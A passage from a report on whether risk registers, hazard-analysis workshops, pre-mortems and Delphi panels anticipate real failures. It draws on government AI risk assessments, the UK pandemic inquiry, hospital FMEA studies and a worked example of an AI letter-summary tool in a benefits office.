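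The team came up with more than 100 hypothetical risks, too many to watch, so it held workshops to pick 33 priorities by how likely and how severe it expected each risk to be. It acknowledges that both were hard to judge, and it revised its ratings over time. Each category of risk had one person in charge. The team met for 45 minutes every fortnight to discuss what people had noticed, and it tracked some risks through data it already had, such as how often people logged in.

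Government Communications does not report how many of the risks materialised. The team demoted some of the 33 because they "did not materialise" or because the safeguards were good enough, and it added new risks as they emerged. The published account does not separate the risks that never arose, which were false alarms, from those held back by safeguards such as training, which were successful forecasts. It also does not count the new risks, which would show what the original list had missed. It does not follow up the 70 or so risks dropped in the workshops, so readers cannot tell whether any of them became real failures. The fortnightly meetings probably generated most of the information needed for these counts.

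Assist also had an unusually strong team of behavioural scientists, data scientists, AI engineers, evaluation specialists and communications experts. Because the tool was already in use, the team could read real prompts. A small office that is still deciding whether to buy a tool has neither advantage, although it could ask the supplier for a trial and read the prompts its staff write.

### Seventeen US assessments in ninety days

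Officials who start without users or data produce much thinner registers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies that look after critical infrastructure, such as dams, hospitals and banks, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors and send the results to the Department of Homeland Security within 90 days. Nine agencies wrote 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for a subsector.

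In a December 2024 report, GAO, the congressional auditor, checked all 17 assessments for six things that federal guidance says a risk assessment should contain. Every assessment listed uses of AI in its sector, and all but one listed ways to reduce the risks. Only one gave any likelihoods. None measured the level of risk, which GAO defines as a combination of how probable a harm is and how bad it would be. Ten did not link their remedies to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part. One agency wrote that there were several strategies for keeping computer networks reliable but named none.

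The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that their sectors had little data on the uses or the risks. The DHS template contributed to the gaps in the assessments too, because it had no place for likelihoods or a level of risk and did not require agencies to match remedies to risks. Most agencies said they had followed it, and the gaps in their assessments closely resemble those in the template.

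The template's risk categories may also have shaped the content. They were attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or running of AI. Two of the three are about attackers, so an official working through them would spend most of the time on hackers. Ordinary failures of a working tool, such as a summary that leaves something out, share the third category with everything else that can go wrong.

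GAO audited completeness but did not examine whether the agencies had listed the right risks. It also withheld the names of the sectors because the material could be sensitive, so outsiders can't compare the lists with what has happened since.

Asking for likelihoods might not have improved the assessments. An official with three months and no data would have guessed, and multiplying the guess into a risk score would have made it look more solid than it was. Asking for the guess is still worthwhile, because someone can check it later and learn how well officials judge likelihoods. Using the guess to decide which risks get attention is harder to defend.

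DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance. A new template in August 2024 closed some of the gaps, such as by matching remedies to uses of AI, but it still did not fully cover likelihood. DHS then promised to fix the rest by 31 March 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and DHS says a further order in March led it to pause the wider infrastructure policy for a review. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with a new target of 31 March 2027. If DHS meets that date, the corrected guidance will come more than three years after the assessments it was meant to improve.

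### Canada's questionnaire

According to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, a government directive requires federal agencies that deploy automated decision systems to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The assessment covers effects on rights, fairness and accountability. Agencies fill in an online questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, and their answers produce a percentage score that places the system in one of four levels. These range from Level I, "little to no impact" (up to 25%), to Level IV, "very high impact" (above 75%). The level determines which safeguards the directive requires.

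The agency also answers questions about the measures it will take to reduce the risks. If those answers earn at least 80% of the points available, the form takes 15% off the impact score, so an official whose system scores just above a threshold may be able to bring it down a level by promising more safeguards. Carrying out the measures does not lower the level further. To change the level, the agency would have to complete a new assessment with updated information.

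Some questions on the Canadian form would help the benefits office. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study of several such forms, describes the form's impact section as more thorough than its US federal counterpart, with many more questions about the setting in which people use the system. One question is whether the system will carry out an assessment or other operation that a human would not otherwise have done. An honest answer from the office would be that nobody used to summarise the letters because everybody read them.

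A questionnaire's score can determine which safeguards a system gets. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system that handles Employment Insurance workload gives it 30 points, which puts it at Level I. At that level, the directive requires no peer review or notice to the people affected, and it allows decisions without direct human involvement, though the department must publish a general explanation of common results. The low rating may be fair, since a system that sorts cases can do less harm than one that decides them. But if the department underestimated a risk in its answers, the low score also removed checks that might have caught the mistake.

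This questionnaire can't be scored for recall because it produces a level, not a list of failures. A researcher could test whether systems at higher levels later caused more harm than systems at lower ones, but there would have been few to compare. The World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 published assessments as of August that year. Neither *Bureaucratic Silences*, which is about the register, nor the classroom study compares completed forms with later events. The forms are public, so a researcher could make that comparison, provided they save each version before the department updates it.

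### How the UK scores national risks

Registers of national emergencies are much older than registers of AI risks, and the UK's has faced a severe test. The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. Each risk is assigned to a lead department. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition, that department describes a reasonable worst case and estimates the percentage chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, or two years for malicious acts such as terrorism. The department also scores the harm on seven dimensions, including deaths and injuries, essential services and the economy. Panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the result.

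This procedure is better than the one in the AI toolkit. Each percentage applies to a stated period, each likelihood level covers a range about five times higher than the level below, and a confidence rating shows how good the evidence is. The government plots likelihood and impact on a grid, so readers can see when a risk is both rare and catastrophic, which a single number would not show.

The likelihood scales also differ sharply, although both run from 1 to 5. In the 2026 national register, level 5 starts at 25% and level 1 is anything under 0.2%. A 30% chance is a 3 in the AI toolkit but a 5 in the national register, and the national levels 1, 2 and 3 all fit inside the toolkit's level 1. The scales differ because national emergencies are rarer than software faults, but an official who works with both documents needs to keep track of which scale a score comes from.

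### The wrong pandemic

The register failed badly for pandemics. The chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". According to the Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the national assessments contained only two worst cases for infectious disease in humans. In 2019 the worst case for pandemic influenza was 820,000 deaths. For a new disease other than influenza, it was 200 deaths and 2,000 other casualties, based on the outbreak of SARS in 2002 and 2003. Covid-19 belonged in the second group and killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, at least a thousand times the deaths in that group's worst case.

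The estimate of how likely an influenza pandemic was seems reasonable, but the list of scenarios mistakenly left out a new disease that spread as widely as influenza. Officials told the incoming health secretary in 2018 that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, or about 14% over five years, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Experts across the Western world also rated influenza as the greatest danger of its kind, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is. For a new disease, the Department of Health and Social Care adopted only a scenario based on SARS, although the expert committee behind it had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond an outbreak on that scale.

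The Inquiry found five flaws in the method. It relied too heavily on one scenario and its likelihood. Planners concentrated on coping with illness and death instead of preventing them. They neglected how one emergency, or the government's response to it, can set off others, and they overlooked people whose poverty or poor health made them vulnerable. The risk assessments were also too loosely connected to the plans for dealing with the risks.

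A small office can also easily come to depend on a single scenario. The benefits office's register might have one serious entry for the AI tool, an outage at the supplier, with a sound plan for going back to reading letters by hand. That plan wouldn't help if the tool kept running but gave wrong results.

From 2008 to 2019 the national assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a contingency plan for SARS. When the Inquiry asked for the plan, the government could not produce it, and the Inquiry is not satisfied that it ever existed. The Inquiry received only interim plans that two public health bodies had written for their own purposes. This is a worse problem than poor coordination between risks and plans. Anyone reading a register should ask to see the document behind each planned action, which takes a few minutes and needs no forecasting skill.

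Copying made risk assessments worse. Scotland's only risk assessment, from 2018, replaced British population figures with Scottish ones but did not analyse how Scotland differed. The scores in the Welsh Government's corporate register implied that it had become better at coping with a pandemic, but its most senior official later told the Inquiry that the risks had been "too generalised" and the scores should have been higher. AI risk assessments can also be too general if many offices download one template and change only the name of the service.

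Officials had been warned about the method. In 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister that departments used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He repeated the point twice in 2014. His successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote in July 2019 that the method did not capture links between risks well enough. The head of the Cabinet Office unit in charge agreed to explore this, months before the pandemic began.

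She also gave the Inquiry the best argument for the old approach, which was that nobody can plan for everything and her unit did not have the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Some selection is unavoidable, but the Inquiry answered that it should reflect the range of what could happen and should not be driven mainly by likelihood. It drew on a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had told the government that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation" because it was too hard to assess with confidence across all risks. The Academy thought impact and preparedness should drive decisions instead.

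The advice to give likelihood less weight suits AI in public services, where likelihoods are usually guesses. But departments still need to check that a failure is plausible, or every disaster somebody can imagine will compete for the same budget. The advice works best for measures that help with many failures at once, such as keeping the original letters where staff can find them.

The pandemic is weak evidence about the other entries in risk registers, because it is a single case and got an inquiry because it went so wrong. But it shares one important feature with AI failures. There were few past examples, so officials modelled the new danger on the last one they had seen.

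The government has changed some of this. According to UK Government (2025), by mid-2025 five groups of outside experts were reviewing risks, and the Royal Academy of Engineering was helping to develop a pilot that considers how well the country could respond to a wider range of scenarios. The Inquiry had asked ministers to abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole system, but the government kept it and gave the Cabinet Office a joint leading role. A review of the scoring method covers multiple scenarios, and in the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), the government promises to make the resulting changes from 2027.

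The register still describes a reasonable worst case for each risk. The pandemic entry now covers unknown diseases, with a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years and a catastrophic impact. The old estimate of 3% a year is within that range, so the government could correct its worst mistake by describing a different pandemic, without changing its view of how likely a pandemic is.

### AI in the 2025 and 2026 registers

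The government adds some risks to the register after similar events have happened. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 95 risks, counting linked scenarios. Two are new: "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and cyberattacks on water systems, which follows reports of such attacks. Adding them was sensible, but a test of the register's foresight has to use an edition published before the events in question. For example, the Cabinet Office's 2026 report lists the emergencies that the government responded to over the previous year, including two terrorist attacks, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship and record June heat. These fit easily under headings in the 2026 register, but it was published in July 2026, after they had all happened.

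AI appears in the register as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that wears down the economy, security or way of life. The 2023 edition already mentioned it, with misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples, and it remained a chronic risk in the 2025 edition. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 such risks, discusses it further. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, did not say that it would, but pointed to a separate AI risk register, kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include them.

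The government treats AI as a chronic risk and assesses chronic risks differently from emergencies, so AI has no position on the grid of likelihood and impact. This is reasonable, because AI affects fraud, cyberattacks, jobs and hospitals in different ways, and a single score for all of them would mean very little. But some AI failures would meet the government's definition of an acute risk, which is a discrete, time-bound event that needs an emergency response. One example is a faulty update that stopped benefit payments across the country overnight. The nearest entry in the register is probably digital resilience failure, which would fit an outage better than a system that keeps running and pays people the wrong amounts.

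The 2026 edition puts more of the work on departments. At every update, the owner of each risk must provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, show up in that risk and make it worse. Officials responsible for the risk of floods, power cuts or disruption to the courts now have to foresee how AI will affect those risks. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster and easier to launch. That is probably the easiest case, because the officials responsible for that risk already work with computers.

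## Do hazard-analysis workshops and pre-mortems find the failures that later happen?

Hazard-analysis workshops and pre-mortems are exercises for thinking of risks, whereas a register mainly gives officials a place to write them down. Hospitals have run hazard analyses of their own services for years, and researchers have compared a few of the resulting lists with one another and with incident reports. These comparisons are probably the closest test so far of whether people who know a service can foresee its failures.

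### Going through a process step by step

Hospitals use a hazard analysis called failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). A team maps a process and lists how each step could fail. It rates each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for how severe it is, how often it will happen and how hard it is to detect. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a "risk priority number" and recommends changes, usually starting with the failures that have the highest numbers.

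In the invented benefits office, the list might include these entries, with equally invented ratings.

| Step | Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post room scans the letter | Scan goes into another claimant's file | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
| System writes the summary | Summary invents a date | 6 | 4 | 5 | 120 |
| System writes the summary | Summary omits a medical fact | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
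| Caseworker opens the file | Caseworker reads only the summary | 7 | 8 | 9 | 504 |

Caseworkers reading only the summary ranks highest, because that failure is both frequent and hard to detect. But the scores for different failures depend on each other. If staff read every original, they would catch most of the missing medical facts, and the omission of those facts might score 3 for detection, giving a product of 108. If staff have stopped reading the originals, it should score 9 or 10 for detection. In FMEA, the team scores each failure separately, so it has to notice such links itself.

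Multiplying three ratings causes the same trouble as multiplying two. A cancer centre in north-west England ran an FMEA on its lung radiotherapy, and the team gave "wrong patient" a severity of 10. The team also rated it rare and easy to detect, with a 2 for each, so its product was 40 and it ranked 31st of 36. Positioning a patient up to 5 millimetres off for one session was rated 4, 9 and 7, and its product of 252 was the fourth highest.

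In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, the centre's physicists recommend writing the ratings side by side, with severity first, instead of multiplying them. They subtract 1 from each rating so that it fits into one digit. The wrong-patient failure then gets the code 911, near the top of the list. Only four of the ten failures with the highest codes were also among the ten with the highest products. The code also has a weakness, because it ranks any failure with a severity of 10 above every failure with a 9, however rare it is.

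The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is faster. A facilitator takes a group through the same steps and asks "what if" questions using guide words such as "missing", "late" or "wrong". "What if the summary is missing something?" would probably bring up the dialysis letter, since experienced caseworkers have seen others like it. "What if the summary is wrong?" should bring up the invented date. Guide words are less likely to make the group think of caseworkers who stop opening the originals, because nothing has visibly gone wrong at that step. The facilitator would have to ask something like "What if the summaries are good for six months?"

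### Two groups, two lists

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried SWIFT and a version of FMEA adapted for health care on a London service. Pharmacists there manage patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Each method was used by a separate group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, none of whom had used either method before. The groups met on the same day and had the same facilitators and process map. The SWIFT group listed 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group listed 72 in six hours, including lunch.

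Two of the researchers then matched the lists. The FMEA group had thought of 17 of the SWIFT group's 61 risks, partly covered another 11 and missed 33. The SWIFT group had missed 42 of the FMEA group's 72. The overlap was no better for the risks that mattered most. The FMEA group marked 12 risks as both top-rated and in need of further analysis. The SWIFT group had fully matched none of these, partly covered five and missed seven, such as the chance of losing track of patients who don't turn up.

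Matching risks takes judgement, and the two researchers agreed only moderately on their first attempt. They still used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, as the benefits office did with its two lists, and arrived at 190. The groups had named about 110 between them, so by that estimate they missed about 80.

This experiment can't show which technique is better, because the groups differed in people and time as well as in method. Potts and colleagues prefer FMEA, partly because they report that only the FMEA group said it had learned of new hazards. However, in their table of answers, all five SWIFT participants said they had.

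Teams that use the same technique also produce different lists. In two hospitals run by the same English NHS trust, separate teams did an FMEA of the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012), an essay for medical laboratories, compares the results. Each team listed about 50 failures, of which 17 were on both lists. They did not agree on the five most important. One team's risk priority numbers added up to 1,165 and the other's to 4,518. The teams made 26 and 39 recommendations, with only 9 in common.

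The overlap formula gives 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or about 147 possible failures, of which the two teams had named 83. So each team alone had found roughly a third. A hospital with only one of these lists could not have told how much it left out. Some hazard analyses still express their results as a share of all the risk. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review, describes a SWIFT exercise in which the groups listed 102 risks and the top 20 recommendations supposedly covered about 75% of the total estimated risk, which could include only risks that somebody had thought of.

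### What the lists missed

The lists from the two antibiotics teams and the lung radiotherapy team were also checked against reports that staff had filed. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) describes the same check for the planning of stereotactic body radiotherapy, which aims high doses at small targets.

| Process | Failures listed | Incidents on record | Incidents of a listed type |
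|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics (two teams) | about 83 | 22 | 13 (59%) |
| Lung radiotherapy | 36 | 38 | 25 (66%) |
| Stereotactic radiotherapy planning | 63 | 33 | 20 (61%) |

In Yang and colleagues' study, the FMEA team failed to list 13 of the 33 near misses that staff reported, or 39%. Yang and colleagues report a much better result, 17%, because they divide the 13 by 76, a total that includes 43 failures the team had listed but nobody had reported. Precision was 32%, since 20 of the 63 listed failures had occurred.

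In two of the three cases, staff tended to overlook things that people fail to do. Seven of the nine antibiotic incidents that the teams had not foreseen were omitted doses, the most common kind of incident in the records. Both teams had examined the prescribing and giving of these drugs in detail but had not listed the possibility that a patient doesn't get them. The lung team's 13 unforeseen incidents included six delays, three problems with appointment times and two occasions when staff did not take a scan that was due. Its organisers noticed afterwards that the team had mostly discussed mistaken actions. People who are asked how a step could fail seem to think of someone doing it badly rather than not doing it.

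This matters for the benefits office because leaving things out is one of the main ways an AI summary can fail. The lung team's organisers suggest asking, at every step, what makes sure it happens. For the summary tool, the question would be what makes sure a medical fact in the letter reaches the caseworker, and the only answer is that the caseworker might read the letter.

The failures that the radiotherapy staff missed were mostly minor. Yang and colleagues found that these had significantly lower severity ratings than the ones on the list, and the failures the lung team missed were also rated low. A benefits office can't rely on its missed failures being minor. A delay in planning radiotherapy may do the patient no measurable harm, but a delay in a benefit payment may itself be the harm.

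These tests were also easier than real foresight. The incidents in the antibiotics study had happened before the teams met, so staff could have remembered them, and Yang and colleagues also used historical reports. Caseworkers about to get their first AI tool have no past incidents with it to remember. But staff report only some of what goes wrong. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, which describes the check on the antibiotics lists, cites a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up about 6% of the adverse events found in patients' records. Recall against everything that happened could therefore be higher or lower than 60%, though for a new AI tool 60% is probably optimistic.

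The staff's ratings matched the incident reports even less well than their lists did. The antibiotics teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the people who had reported similar incidents expected them to recur about once a year. The teams also expected the failures to do more harm than the reported incidents had. Because so many incidents go unreported, nobody knows which group was right about the frequency.

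The lung team's members did not even agree with each other. When they rated 34 possible failures separately, their ratings for half of them differed by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. This was because some had pictured a severe but unlikely version of a failure and others a mild and common one. "Summary omits a medical fact" would cause the same confusion, because the omitted fact could be dialysis or a sprained wrist.

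### Whether more groups would help

Defenders of hazard analysis can reply that low overlap is a reason to hold several workshops rather than abandon them. If each group independently finds 34% of the possible failures, as the antibiotics teams seem to have done, two groups together find 56%, three find 71% and four find 81%. Potts and colleagues similarly recommend combining several methods for anticipating failures with several for reviewing past incidents.

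Running more groups produces a fuller list of hazards, as long as the groups differ in the right ways. In the warfarin service, earlier investigations of critical incidents had found that communication with other parts of the health service, particularly family doctors, was a key problem. Neither workshop said much about it, because both used a map that covered only what the service itself controlled. More groups using the same map would have missed the same problem. The FMEA group did ask whether patients understood their treatment, but the facilitators set the question aside because it didn't fit the structure, and it never reached the final results.

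A benefits office could easily make this mistake by starting its map when a letter arrives and ending it when a caseworker decides. The map would then leave out the supplier's updates and the local charity adviser who helps the claimant write the letter. To avoid this, one group could start from the office's process and another from the claimant's side, with someone from the charity present.

Using more teams doesn't solve the problem of ranking, because if four teams produce four different top fives, a manager still has to choose. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* suggests that teams need not score potential failures, because people may end up trying to lower the numbers instead of protecting patients. That is good advice about ratings from 1 to 10, but less so about estimates of the percentage chance that a failure will happen by a given date.

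Hazard-analysis workshops also take a lot of staff time. Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, averaged published hospital studies and found that an FMEA took eight people eight meetings of an hour and a half, or 96 staff hours, according to figures quoted by Westgard. The lung team needed only about 30 hours. It saved time by having one physicist draft the list beforehand, so the group contributed just four of the 36 entries. In the warfarin experiment, the SWIFT group spent 10 staff hours on 61 risks, and the FMEA group spent 27.5 on 72. A small office would probably do better to hold two short SWIFT sessions with different people than one long FMEA, and to spend some of the time it saves reading old complaints.

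Once the tool is running, staff can add new failures to the list as they occur. In the radiotherapy department described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer checks whether each relevant incident report matches a failure already on the list. An office that did this and kept its original list could track recall (the share of reported failures that were on the original list) with little extra work.

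### Hazard analysis of AI tools

Radiotherapy departments have applied these methods to AI. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies, three quarters of which used FMEA. Five concerned Ethos, a treatment system whose software uses AI to help adapt the plan to each day's scan. Two German studies with the same lead author, from 2022 and 2024, listed 122 and 111 possible failures of Ethos, and each picked out 20 as the most serious. The reviewers collected each study's hazards, ratings and recommendations but not what went wrong later, so the review can't be used to judge how good the lists were.

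The length of a hazard list is not a reliable guide to how well a workshop foresaw failures either. The studies in the review listed from 7 to 594 hazards, partly because they covered more or less of the process and partly because some teams split failures more finely than others. Hindmarsh and colleagues also found that the recommended remedies tended to add to the department's workload. This could backfire in a benefits office if the remedy for every failure is another check by the caseworker, leaving her less time to open the original letters.

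Outside radiotherapy, the NHS and the Dutch government have their own versions of hazard analysis. England's clinical safety standards have for years required both the makers of health software and the organisations that deploy it to keep a hazard log, which lists the ways a product could harm patients, with causes and safeguards. For an AI note-taker that listens to a consultation and drafts the record, one such hazard would be leaving out an allergy, an error comparable to the dialysis letter. As with a risk register, checking whether the log foresaw later failures requires the version from before launch.

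The 2021 Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment is a guided discussion within a public body. People in different roles discuss why they want an algorithm, what data goes in, how staff will use the results and which fundamental rights are at stake. In a benefits office, the question of how staff will use the results seems most likely to reveal a habit of not opening the originals. The hospital results suggest holding the discussion twice, with different people, and comparing the answers.

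### Assuming that the project has failed

In a pre-mortem, which needs no map, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason for the failure they can think of, including those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until they have read them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. In the benefits office, the manager might say that it is next December and she has just switched off the summary tool for good. One caseworker might write that a woman on dialysis lost her payments, and another that nobody had opened an original letter since the summer.

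People who recommend pre-mortems often cite a gain of 30%, which comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, and the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. *Performing a project premortem*, the 2007 Harvard Business Review article by the psychologist Gary Klein that made the method popular, misreports this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. A team that would have thought of ten reasons might therefore think of thirteen, but recall goes up only if some of the extra three are real failures.

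In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, which Collins also describes, 178 students used one of several methods to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, as the NATO survey suggests officials often are. The experiment did not measure whether the students became better at telling a good plan from a bad one.

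The most useful experiment on foresight is by Gallop and Bischoff in 2016. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Some teams held a pre-mortem and others an ordinary brainstorm, each for 45 minutes. The plan came from a real project that had run into a serious problem nobody had foreseen. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, checked whether the teams named that problem. According to Collins, the pre-mortem teams were better at this and also produced more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. The experiment does test recall, but it covers only one project, and the participants were programme managers and engineers working on an engineering problem. An organiser could easily set up a similar test for AI by giving caseworkers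 the original plan for a public-service algorithm that later failed, with the names removed, and checking whether they named the cause.

Pre-mortems may also help people carry out a plan. Teams of army cadets that used them before timed field exercises committed fewer fouls than teams that checked their plans in the standard military way, and took no longer.

Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure made participants less confident, but also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Caseworkers in a pre-mortem might similarly write that the supplier's model was poor and leave out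 that they had stopped checking it. The participants were thinking about their own personal success, so the effect may be weaker in an office, where people can also blame colleagues. The manager could still ask everyone for one reason that concerns the office itself.

A pre-mortem may not need a meeting. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, compared students who did one alone with students who worked in groups, and found no significant difference in how confident they were in a plan or how well they felt they understood it. The study had 43 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. But if an office can't free its staff for an afternoon, asking them to write down alone why the plan might fail looks like a reasonable substitute.

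Pre-mortems are especially difficult for governments because a written list of reasons why a policy will fail is embarrassing if it leaks. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have run pre-mortems inside the US government, warn that the results, or news of the exercise itself, could reach the press or Congress and weaken support for the strategy, and that some participants may use the exercise to dilute or delay a plan. They therefore held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. This probably makes people more candid, but it also means that nobody can later count what the participants foresaw. Government Communications, which described its search for hidden risks in Assist as a pre-mortem, did publish an account. An office worried about leaks could collect the reasons on unsigned slips, type them up without names and keep one dated copy.

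## How accurate are Delphi panels?

A Delphi panel also collects unsigned answers, but its members see one another's answers between rounds and can change their own. They usually give a number and a reason, and the organiser pools the final answers into one figure, often the median (the middle answer). Because the members never meet, the organiser is responsible for passing on anything important that one of them knows, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*.

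Delphi panels are meant to let people learn what others know without the pressure to agree with the manager. Researchers have tested in laboratories whether this makes answers more accurate, and Japan has half a century of forecasts that can be checked against what happened.

### One round in the benefits office

To get an estimate that staff can check later, the benefits office could ask, "When we check 300 summaries in January, what percentage will omit a medical fact that was in the letter?"

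Suppose five caseworkers answer before the launch. Four have seen only the supplier's demonstration. The fifth, Eve, has used a similar tool in another office and writes that it often left out whatever came at the end of a long letter. The table shows the first estimates and two possible outcomes of the second round.

| Caseworker | First estimate | Second estimate, having read Eve's reason | Second estimate, having seen only the numbers |
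|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Bill | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Carol | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Dan | 5% | 8% | 4% |
| Eve | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| **Median** | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| **Average** | 6.2% | 7% | 3.4% |

In January the staff find 24 omissions in 300 summaries, or 8%. If the caseworkers had read Eve's reason, their median estimate would have moved from 5 percentage points too low to 2 percentage points too low. If they had seen only the numbers, Eve might have decided that she had misunderstood the question and changed her estimate to match the others. The panel would then have agreed closely on a figure that was badly wrong.

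Some arithmetic explains why agreement can do harm. For any set of estimates:

(error of the average)² = average of (each person's error)² − variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures how much people disagree. Subtracting it from the average squared error of the estimates gives the squared error of the panel's average. In the first round this is 52.6 − 49.4 = 3.2, so the average is 1.8 points off. In the numbers-only round it is 22.2 − 1.0 = 21.2, so the average is 4.6 points off. The caseworkers' individual estimates got better overall, mostly because Eve's did, but the panel's average got worse because the individual errors no longer cancelled out.

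This also makes the simple average of everyone's first answers the right baseline for Delphi. It takes one round instead of two and needs no feedback. In the example, the first-round average was closer to 8% than the median was after two rounds, because the one extreme answer came from the person who had relevant knowledge. If Eve had given that answer only because she disliked computers, the median would have been the safer choice.

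In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), participants talk to each other between their two private estimates. Ann could ask Eve how long the letters were, and the group could settle whether a misspelt drug name counts as an omission, which is hard to do through written comments. But Eve would have to explain herself in front of her colleagues, perhaps including her manager, so IDEA suits questions about a supplier's tool better than questions about the caseworkers' own habits.

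### What the experiments found

The older nominal group technique also has people estimate, talk and estimate again, so experiments with nominal groups are a reasonable guide to IDEA.

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed studies comparing Delphi with other ways of pooling judgements. Delphi was more accurate than simply pooling separate estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, such as nominal groups.

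These tallies record how often Delphi won, but not by how much. The tally against discussion groups also slightly overstates Delphi's advantage on numerical estimates. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) removed two studies that had not measured the accuracy of such estimates, which left Delphi with three wins, one loss and two ties. Rowe and Wright warned that the typical laboratory version of Delphi differs from the original idea in important ways, which makes it hard to generalise from these studies.

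Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own experiment. They randomly divided 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania into 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Most groups had four to six members and an hour to answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. For example, they were told that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and asked for the figure in 2000. Some groups held an ordinary meeting, some worked as nominal groups, and some were two-round Delphi panels whose members saw one another's estimates and comments. The rest traded in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts whose final value depends on the right answer.

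| Method | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 |

The order favors Delphi, but over all ten questions the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and was never significantly worse, while the markets were worse than the meetings on three. Delphi was also the only method significantly more accurate than the average of its members' estimates before they interacted, though the gain was modest.

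Before the experiment, the researchers asked eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, to guess how the methods would rank. None expected ordinary meetings to beat any of the other methods, and their combined ranking put Delphi first and prediction markets second. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which markets did as well as Delphi. However, the students found markets by far the hardest method to use, and caseworkers probably would too.

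For a department, the conditions of the experiment matter more than the ranking. The students had no boss in the room, and they had little to tell one another because they knew roughly the same things. Graefe and Armstrong expect ordinary meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy, and structured methods to help more where people have different information. A benefits office has both a hierarchy and staff who know different things. This is a good argument for anonymity, but it rests on a prediction they did not test.

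No way of combining guesses can supply knowledge that nobody on the panel has. If the office has nobody like Eve, a Delphi panel will only average five people's impressions of a sales demonstration. The afternoon would be better spent checking 50 trial summaries against the letters.

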